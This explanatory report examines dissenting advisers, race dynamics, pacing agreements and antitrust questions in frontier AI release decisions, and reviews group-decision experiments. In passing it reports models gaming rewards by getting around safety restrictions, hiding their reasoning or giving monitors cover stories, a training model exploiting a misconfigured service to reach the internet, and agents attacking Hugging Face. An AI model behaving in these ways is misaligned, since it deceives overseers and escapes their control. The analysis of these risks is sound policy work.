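# Dissenting advisers and restraint in AI release and escalation decisions

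## The decision and the people who advise on it

Before they train, release or arm an AI system, AI developers and governments take advice from safety staff, review committees, outside evaluators and, increasingly, other AI systems. The *decision-maker* is whoever can order the training, release or use of a model, whatever the advisers say. A *dissenting adviser* is a person, committee or AI system that recommends against the option the decision-maker favours. A *recommendation to hold* is advice not to proceed, or to wait until the developer meets stated conditions. Medicine, spaceflight and foreign policy have long had dissenting advisers. In AI, the role drew wide public attention in November 2026 because of a dispute at two leading companies.

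*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Proposals under debate included keeping future frontier models (the most capable of their time) inside the company and no longer training new ones. Staff disagreed about whether anyone could solve the control problem.

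They had technical reasons to worry. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding attempts that pass tests, also makes models better at cheating to get the reward, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or produce a cover story for the people monitoring them. Several employees also said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that profit would take priority.

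OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility began in training and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In Mills's account, neither reply addressed the charge about profits, which IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* also noted.

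Two dozen unnamed people, some of them outside the companies, cannot show how widely staff hold these views. Axios wrote a week later, in an article reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), that Anthropic's chief executive had confirmed some of the reporting. He confirmed only that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as writing that no security incident, or credible suspicion of one, lay behind the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October. The delay is evidence of restraint, but nothing public links it to staff objections.

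Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are large, and that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to doubt the last point, so an adviser who wants a halt can challenge that safety claim. The newsletter writer thezvi challenges it from outside the company in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's example draws other companies into a race for capability as well as good practice, and that even the best practice is still far from adequate.

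### From training run to use

The staff proposals concerned two steps, release and training, and advice means something different at each. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy post of 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. External deployment needs to be divided further, because a developer can take back much more from a few chosen customers than from the public or an army.

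**Starting a training run.** Holding a run before it begins delays the developer and weakens its competitive position, but the developer can lift the hold on any day. Advice is still useful after the run starts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that a developer should have structured safety documentation before *continuing* any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated step. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

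A developer can stop a run and delete or lock away the model, but it cannot undo what the model has already done outside its test environment. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the November post by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on 20 September a research model in training exploited a misconfigured network service and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot be undone either, because whoever copies them keeps them. Protection against such theft was one of Anthropic's reasons for postponing its run.

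In an **internal deployment**, the developer's own staff and systems use the model, before or without a public release. At OpenAI, this step widens what a model can reach, even though it sounds cautious. IT之家 lists the open internet, the company's chat system, its code and its internal infrastructure. That supports Anthropic's reply to the proposal to keep models in-house. Managers can withdraw the access later, but they will have a harder time removing the code the model wrote or the research it contributed, especially if that work went into its successor.

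For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic exempts safety and security work and decides for itself which work qualifies. The objection is fair, but even with the exemptions, the wait gives an adviser time to examine a finished model before Anthropic uses it to help build another.

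In a **limited release**, the developer gives access only to selected customers or only for selected uses. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes one version under discussion, in which outsiders would reach advanced systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. The developer knows who its users are, can watch for trouble and can close accounts, but users keep whatever they have already made or learned.

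**Public release.** A company can shut down a public service, but by then outsiders may have used the model's answers to train a second model with similar abilities and none of the safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes this practice. No one can recall the second model, and if the company has published the original model's weights, it cannot cut off access to that model either.

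**Military or police use.** In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract with the US Department of Defense, and Claude became the first frontier model authorised for US classified networks, according to an analysis from Fudan University. Anthropic barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. A government can cancel an authorisation, but that does not undo a strike or the harm an arrest does before any court reviews it. The developer decides whether to supply the model and on what terms, but officers and officials then decide each use, perhaps on a network that the developer's safety staff cannot see. Advisers inside the company therefore have to give their advice before it signs the contract.

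Later steps on this path are usually harder to reverse, but not always. A model that escapes its test environment during training can do more lasting harm than a small release to known customers. An adviser who waits for the release decision may have missed the most important step.

### Advice, veto and decision

An adviser can only recommend. A person with a *veto* can stop a decision but cannot order one. For example, a regulator that can block a release has no power to make a company train a model. The decision-maker can proceed despite a recommendation to hold, which is called an *override*, but cannot lawfully proceed despite a veto.

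OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. An internal group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. The rules forbid the release of a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and at the "Critical" level they also require safeguards during development. These requirements do not amount to an automatic veto, because leadership can reject the advisers' view and so decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

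OpenAI has a central system for stopping research jobs, and OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds as the longest wait between a decision to intervene and the end of a model's output. That figure excludes the time between a warning and the decision, which may be minutes or weeks.

The employees in Mills's account appear to have had less than a formal advisory role. Her sources describe debate and fear, but no votes. The employees were *raising a concern*, passing a warning up the chain of command, and they depended on someone above them to turn it into a recommendation.

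Amodei has proposed a law that would let government agencies or authorised third parties veto a model that poses an unacceptable risk. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, it would also let the government halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily. Decision-makers rarely ask for someone who can overrule them, but the request makes sense if he expects competition to push him, or his rivals, into overriding good advice. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, calls the plan regulatory capture, because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and small ones cannot. Both men could be right, since a veto may restrain the large companies and still burden their small competitors more.

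Without a veto, restraint is voluntary, and the company that begins a pause can end it. After an earlier Anthropic slowdown, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" but so far had only ad hoc decisions. The six-week delay has the same weakness because, as Tech Trenches observes, no outsider saw the original start date, and Anthropic alone will judge when its preparations are good enough.

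### False alarms and missed dangers

An adviser can err by advising the developer to hold back a safe system (a *false alarm*) or by clearing an unsafe one (a *missed danger*). Unless the evidence perfectly separates safe systems from unsafe ones, an adviser can eliminate one kind of error only by making the other.

An invented example shows why. Suppose an adviser reviews 100 models, 90 safe and 10 unsafe, and counts how many of three warning signs each shows. Of the safe models, 50 show no sign, 25 show one, 12 show two and 3 show all three. Of the unsafe models, 1 shows no sign, 2 show one, 3 show two and 4 show all three. The adviser must choose how many signs are enough for a hold.

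| The adviser recommends a hold for | False alarms | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| every model | 90 | 0 |
| one sign or more | 40 | 1 |
| two signs or more | 15 | 3 |
| three signs | 3 | 6 |
| no model | 0 | 10 |

One unsafe model shows no warning signs, so an adviser who must never miss a danger has to hold every model. Three safe models show every warning sign, so avoiding all false alarms would mean clearing every model. Any rule in between trades one error for the other. Even the sensible-looking rule of holding a model with two signs produces 22 holds, 15 of them mistaken. A decision-maker who tracks the results would see that the adviser is wrong in about two of every three holds.

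That adviser may still be giving the right advice, because the two errors seldom cause equal losses. Let *p* be the probability that a model is unsafe given the signs it shows, *D* the loss from releasing an unsafe model and *C* the loss from holding a safe one. Releasing the model has an expected loss of *pD* and holding it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*, so holding is better whenever *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *D*). If *D* is nine times *C*, the adviser should hold whenever *p* is above 10 per cent, and the best threshold in the example is two signs. If *D* is thirty times *C*, the best threshold is one sign. If *D* is ninety-nine times *C*, the adviser should hold every model.

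The steps from training to use affect *D*, since irreversible harm is usually a greater loss. Competition affects *C*. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has also said that Anthropic probably gave up a large part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Two honest advisers with identical evidence can thus disagree about a hold because they weigh the losses differently. An adviser and an executive can disagree for the same reason, particularly if the company bears the loss from a false alarm and the public bears the loss from a missed danger. When employees say that executives will choose profit over safety, they are objecting to how executives weigh these losses more than to how they read the evidence.

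Only better evidence reduces both errors at once. If the models in Mills's account do conceal their reasoning, the evidence is getting worse. More unsafe models will show no sign of being unsafe, and an adviser who applies the old rule as carefully as before will miss more of them.

### Rivals, adversaries and sunk costs

A *competitive deployment* is a release or use of AI whose timing depends on what rivals are doing or are expected to do. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had a first version of Claude shortly before ChatGPT appeared and held it back for roughly six months, partly because it was unsure of the model's safety and partly because it did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had real commercial consequences. Concern about rivals was a reason to wait in this case, though it is more often a reason to hurry.

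An *escalatory deployment* is a use of AI that rivals or adversaries are likely to answer by moving faster or using more force. For example, if a government put a frontier model in charge of a fully autonomous weapon, the use that Anthropic's second limit rules out, an adversary that expected machine-speed attacks would have a strong reason to remove human approval from its own weapons. A deployment can be both competitive and escalatory, because the first term describes what drives its timing and the second describes what it provokes.

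*Escalation of commitment* means putting more into a failing course because much has already gone into it. A company that finds signs of deception halfway through an expensive training run, and continues mainly because of what it has spent, is escalating its commitment even if it has no competitors. An agreement among competitors might ease the pressure to release early, but it would not help an executive who cannot bear to write off a run.

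An adviser who recommends a hold may face all of these pressures in one meeting, with uncertain evidence and no veto. Dissent can only help if the adviser is willing to object, despite the risk of raising a false alarm and facing the consequences, and if the decision-maker does something different as a result. The rest of this report examines what produces each of these conditions, and whether the arrangements that produce one also produce the other.

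## Why competition pushes decisions toward release

A rival can change a company's decision about releasing a model even when nobody disputes the danger. In a hypothetical case, a company has a finished model. Waiting a month would cost it $200 million but would give its staff time to cut the chance of a serious failure from 4 per cent to 1 per cent.

If a failure would cost the company $3 billion in damages and lost customers, waiting lowers its expected loss by 3 per cent of that sum, or $90 million. The delay costs more than that, so the company releases. If the executives instead count the harm to everyone, which comes to $20 billion, waiting lowers the expected harm by $600 million and the company should wait. Waiting breaks even when the harm counted is about $6.7 billion. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore wait only if it expects them to be at least a third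 of the total harm.

If a rival will release a similar model anyway, some of the harm may happen whatever the company does, so waiting no longer saves the full $600 million. Waiting is worth its $200 million cost only if it prevents more than a third of the harm. Executives who believe that it would prevent only 30 per cent would release the model even if they cared about everyone equally.

How much harm a hold prevents depends on the kind of danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one poorly guarded model, so holding back a second one may achieve little. But each developer's model poses its own risk of breaking out of its test environment, and a company that repairs its model prevents nearly all the harm that model would have done. After a rival's release, an adviser who recommends a hold has to explain which harm it would still prevent.

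The one-third threshold also depends on counting the company's $200 million as a loss to society as a whole. Suppose $150 million of it is profit on sales that would go to the rival. The rival gains that amount, so the cost to society is closer to $50 million. Waiting is then worthwhile for society if it prevents more than a twelfth of the harm, but the company still loses the full $200 million.

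People inside the companies describe this pressure themselves. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement calling on the US government to support international tools for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who both have influence over the pace. The signers did not all agree on a remedy. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

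### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

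A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *μ* is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than letting an equally safe rival win, so its expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cut also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in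 cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or choose total safety if this value is above 1.

Armstrong and colleagues solve two more cases. If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams take more precautions, and *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second-strongest team divided by *e*. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* = 1.

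| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams raises the risk throughout the model. Adding teams generally raises it too, but can slightly lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. At *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

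In the model, teams are always safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. When enmity is low and *μ* is small, as in the last two rows of the table, knowing every team's capability can be safer than each team knowing only its own. But with two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the risk is 42 per cent when teams know everyone's capability and 33 per cent when they know only their own.

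Every team in the model cuts safety despite knowing exactly how much each cut adds to the chance of disaster, so a warning that only restated the risk would change nothing. An adviser could still help by correcting a mistake the model assumes nobody makes, such as an executive's belief that a rival is closer than it is, or by persuading the decision-maker that a rival's success would be tolerable, which lowers *e*.

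Several of the model's assumptions don't hold for present-day AI companies. In the model, the race ends with one winner, and the losers' systems harm nobody. Real companies release new systems every few months, and a developer in third place can also cause an accident. The model also assumes that each team loses everything it values in a disaster. In the invented example, the company bears only $3 billion of a $20 billion loss, so a real company may have a stronger reason to cut corners than the model implies.

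Safety also may not always slow developers down. *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, from the French technology site Clubic, reports Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's argument that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. He is probably right about faults that customers notice, but customers have less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, such as a cyberattack on another company.

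Finally, the teams choose once, with no regulator, no agreement and no accident to learn from. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge most of these simplifications and suggest that friendly teams could agree to leave the equilibrium. The percentages are not estimates of real risk. The model is useful because it shows that fully informed teams that don't want a disaster can still cause one by racing.

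### What the companies wrote into their policies

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

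OpenAI presented the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". The third condition suggests the same reasoning as in the invented example after the rival's release. Once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere, one company's strict safeguards prevent less harm but burden the company as much as before, or more.

The conditions do limit the clause, since fear that a rival is about to release something is not enough to invoke it, and OpenAI cannot quietly match the rival's standard. But if every developer adopted the same clause, they could all lower their standards towards those of the least careful one. Each small reduction might pass the test of not meaningfully increasing overall risk, even if the reductions together failed it. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar ratchet, in which each team lowers its precautions a little in response to the others. OpenAI's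 leadership makes the final decision, and under the clause, an adviser who recommends holding a release may be relying on a requirement that the company can loosen because of a competitor's conduct.

Anthropic changed its position more directly, by dropping a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards for increasingly capable models, until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor ("Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", February 2026).

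The headline gives the immediate reason. Seven months later, Amodei (2026) made the wider case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, citing AI's benefits and the threat from authoritarian states, as he did again in November. On that view, a company that pauses without a lead loses its influence over how AI develops and prevents little harm.

The condition for a pause resembles the result for fully informed teams in the race model, where the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. It is hardest to meet in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Amodei's November promise to stop if Anthropic could no longer build AI safely appears to have no such condition. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would know when Anthropic had reached that point. An Anthropic adviser would also need to know whether the promise holds when a rival is level with the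 company.

### Does waiting hand the lead to someone worse?

The main objection to restraint is that if a careful developer waits, a careless one will reach each new capability first. The race model supports this objection, because a team that raises its own *s* while the others keep theirs the same is less likely to win. When it loses, a team with fewer precautions wins, so the careful team has given up its chance without making the world safer.

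For a real company, the argument depends on three facts that an adviser can check. The company must be more careful than its rivals, which every developer can claim about itself. The wait must be long enough for it to lose the lead, and losing the lead must reduce its influence. On the last point, thezvi notes Amodei's admission that a company can set an example for the industry from second place. A company that is six weeks behind may still recruit researchers, publish its methods and be heard in Congress. A year's delay would be harder to recover from. Companies do sometimes hold back a release on their own. According to Reuters, OpenAI did so in September when it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

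thezvi also wants Amodei to answer a question put by the writer Scott Alexander: would an indefinite pause be desirable if it included every relevant party? If Amodei would accept such a pause, competition is his real obstacle and an agreement could remove it. If he would refuse, then the benefits of AI and his confidence in its safety are carrying the argument, and evidence about rivals should not settle the matter.

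A newer race model distinguishes situations that the objection treats as the same. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion article, describes this two-player model, which comes from a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Both players pause under some conditions and race under others. Sometimes both would rather pause but fear betrayal. In the remaining case, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints.

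The objection to restraint assumes the situation called Subversion. According to the article, the preprint finds that this situation ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its chip supply is cut. If so, a developer may do more good by sharing its evidence of danger with a rival than by keeping it private. The article criticises Amodei for giving three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

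### Common limits

The objection is much weaker if everyone waits. In the invented example, $150 million of the company's $200 million cost of waiting was lost to the rival. If both companies delay by a month, that loss disappears and waiting costs about $50 million. Waiting saves the company $90 million in losses of its own, so it would choose to wait even if it ignored the harm to everyone else.

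Amodei's September essay proposed a route to such an arrangement. He argued that safety work needed time to catch up because AI was speeding up its own development, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to bring in authoritarian states, including China.

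*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains what the second step might involve. Companies could agree on checkpoints, such as requiring a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate to pass specified alignment tests before further development or release. They could also restrict computing power, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. According to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the leaders of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their quick agreement suggests that each wanted relief from competition with the others, though they gave up nothing by endorsing a slower pace.

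Pachocki made a more specific proposal on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it has not seen. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, so lower scores are better. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to about 47 per cent for the recent model.

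Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Such a rule would let a dissenting adviser point to the limit and the unmet milestone without having to prove that a particular model was dangerous.

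Pachocki lists several of the measure's serious gaps. Developers use different test data, nobody knows the lowest possible score, and perplexity does not reflect improvements made after pretraining, including the reasoning that greatly increased what models can do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the company's progress in that period.

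Tenobrus, who works at the evaluation organisation METR and was speaking personally, considers perplexity a better basis for limits than computing power, because much recent progress has come from using the same computing power more efficiently. But Pachocki's proposal sets no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. He also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*.

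Pachocki accepts that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and in the race model that kind of knowledge can make teams less careful. But Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy hinders the trust an agreement needs. Disclosure is therefore a reasonable risk if a common limit follows, and a worse one if rivals only learn how close they are.

### The antitrust problem

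Competitors who agree to slow down may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements without examining their effects, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output. If a court put an agreement to slow down in this class, Holland & Knight think it unlikely that any safety justification would save it. If the restriction were part of a legitimate collaboration, a court would apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits against its harm to competition.

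Wording could therefore matter a great deal. The firm contrasts a joint promise to slow capability development with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had limited their own options by talking about a slowdown, when they could have described delays as a by-product of shared safety protocols. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, takes the opposite view of the law, arguing that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and favour competition, and that existing doctrine protects them.

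Carmakers in Europe collaborated on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion for this agreement. AI companies that agreed on minimum precautions would be in a similar position if they also agreed not to exceed them.

The companies have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. US agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. By 20 September, four subscribers to AI services had filed a proposed class action, reported in Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). They allege the four developers broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. Public endorsements of an essay do not prove an agreement, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason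 to be nervous. An adviser who writes that the company should hold back because its rivals have promised to do so may create evidence for the plaintiffs. A recommendation based on the company's own model carries less of that risk.

Amodei acknowledges the problem and wants government mediation or an exemption from antitrust rules. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, and David Sacks calls it a pretext for a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also raises Sacks's earlier worry about small competitors. These critics have a point about incentives, since a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when competitors can release their models. The risk of a cartel is greatest if the companies write the limits themselves. A public agency could set limits with less risk, though the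 largest companies would still lobby it.

### Who would enforce a limit

A legal agreement could still fail if nobody could check compliance. Amodei suggests the SALT treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model for a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The New Indian Express objects that SALT capped missiles, which satellites could count, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 similarly left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Evaluators inside a company could see much more than a satellite can, but the company would have to let them in.

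Voluntary limits also leave out any company that refuses to join, so Amodei wants the government to regulate all US frontier developers. But Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". And US law would not bind Chinese developers. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for tighter chip controls gives Chinese officials some reason to agree with that description, and makes it harder for anyone in Beijing to recommend that China hold back too.

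## Assigned critics and people who really disagree

A decision-maker who suspects that competition is distorting a release decision can hear the case against release from two kinds of critic. A *devil's advocate* is assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever they believe, while a *genuine dissenter* argues against it because they think it is wrong. A devil's advocate is easier to arrange, since any colleague can play the part for one meeting and nobody has to take the criticism personally. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, thinks this is the role's main attraction. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a book extract in Spirituality & Health, she writes that people want to "clone the stimulating effects of dissent" without the conflict and dislike that come with it.

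### The same arguments from different speakers

Nemeth and her colleagues published two experiments in 2001 that compared assigned critics with people who really disagreed. The comparison depends on both kinds of critic making the same arguments. If listeners then react differently, the cause must be what they believe about the speaker.

In the first experiment, listeners who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought afterwards of further support for the view they already held, which is called *bolstering*. Genuine dissent tends to produce more divergent thinking, in which people reconsider the question and look at other options. If a critic tells a release team that a model may be hiding its reasoning, a team that bolsters will list reasons why its monitors would catch this. With more divergent thinking, the team might test the monitors or consider releasing the model to only a few customers.

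Listeners in the first experiment did not know what the devil's advocate believed, and may have assumed that the advocate secretly agreed with them. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared a genuine dissenter with three devil's advocates. Listeners knew that one advocate agreed with the assigned position and another disagreed, but did not know the third one's view. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, and the genuine dissenter did better than all three advocates.

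The devil's advocate who was known to believe the assigned position still had less effect than an unassigned dissenter, apparently because someone had assigned the role. A company could therefore reduce a real objector's influence by introducing them as the meeting's devil's advocate.

Nemeth's explanation, in Schlitz's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, points instead to weak incentives, because an assigned critic has little to gain by challenging the majority hard. Weak incentives cannot explain a difference in effect between speakers who make identical arguments. But critics in a real meeting choose their own arguments and decide when to give up, so both problems may weaken a devil's advocate.

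Neither experiment measured whether a group made a better decision, and more solutions, or more original ones, are not always better. Hearing a contrary opinion is also different from arguing about it with colleagues who have to agree on an answer.

### What disagreement does to a group

In 2000, Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues reported that the more members of a group favoured the same option before discussing a joint decision, the more strongly the group preferred information supporting it. They found the same pattern among managers.

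Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, then compared two remedies. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations in groups of three. In some groups all three favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate and some did not. The researchers measured how one-sidedly each group looked for further information.

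Real disagreement prevented one-sided searches for evidence more effectively than a devil's advocate did. Confidence helped to explain the result, since a group that is sure of its choice has less reason to look for evidence against it. A devil's advocate may not reduce that confidence much. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) note that the devil's advocate in the 2002 experiment lowered confidence only slightly, and the drop could have been due to chance.

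A more balanced search helps only if the group then makes a better decision. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested this with 447 students in groups of three. Each group chose one of four candidates for a job as a long-distance airline pilot. The analysis covered 135 groups because technical problems with videotapes ruled out the rest.

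Each candidate had ten attributes. The best candidate had seven good ones and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six attributes per candidate, chosen so that the best candidate seemed to have three good and three bad, while the others seemed to have four good and two bad. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, because group members can identify the best option only by combining what each of them knows. In preliminary tests, 87 per cent of people given all the information chose the best candidate, compared with 11 per cent of people given only one student's share.

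The students recorded their preferences privately, and the experimenters used these to form the groups.

| Members' views before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and nobody preferred the best | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 100% |

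The second row matters most for choosing advisers. Every member of those groups was wrong at the start, yet they found the right answer more often than groups whose members agreed. An adviser who objects to a release for a mistaken reason may therefore still help colleagues notice a danger that nobody had seen. The effect was modest, with a correlation between disagreement and success of about 0.23 that was only just significant (*p* = 0.044), and three-quarters of those groups still chose badly. Adding a member who preferred the best candidate had a larger effect, with a correlation of 0.36.

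In the videotaped discussions, groups whose members disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, against 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts, compared with 54 per cent. They also spent less of their time repeating facts that everyone knew or that supported their own first choices. As a result they said more about the best candidate, which statistically accounted for their better decisions. Members of one group that agreed from the start compared preferences and ended the discussion without exchanging any facts.

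The experimenters could not assign preferences at random. Students who picked the best candidate from partial information may have differed from the others in ways that helped their groups, so the 62 per cent figure may overstate how much a correct dissenter helps.

In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus found that 12 per cent of groups designed to disagree chose the best option, compared with 24 per cent of groups designed to agree. But they had tried to create disagreement by giving members different information, and according to Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, at most 15 of the 57 groups ended up with the intended mix of preferences, so giving advisers different briefings does not guarantee that they will disagree.

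### Stopping a failing course

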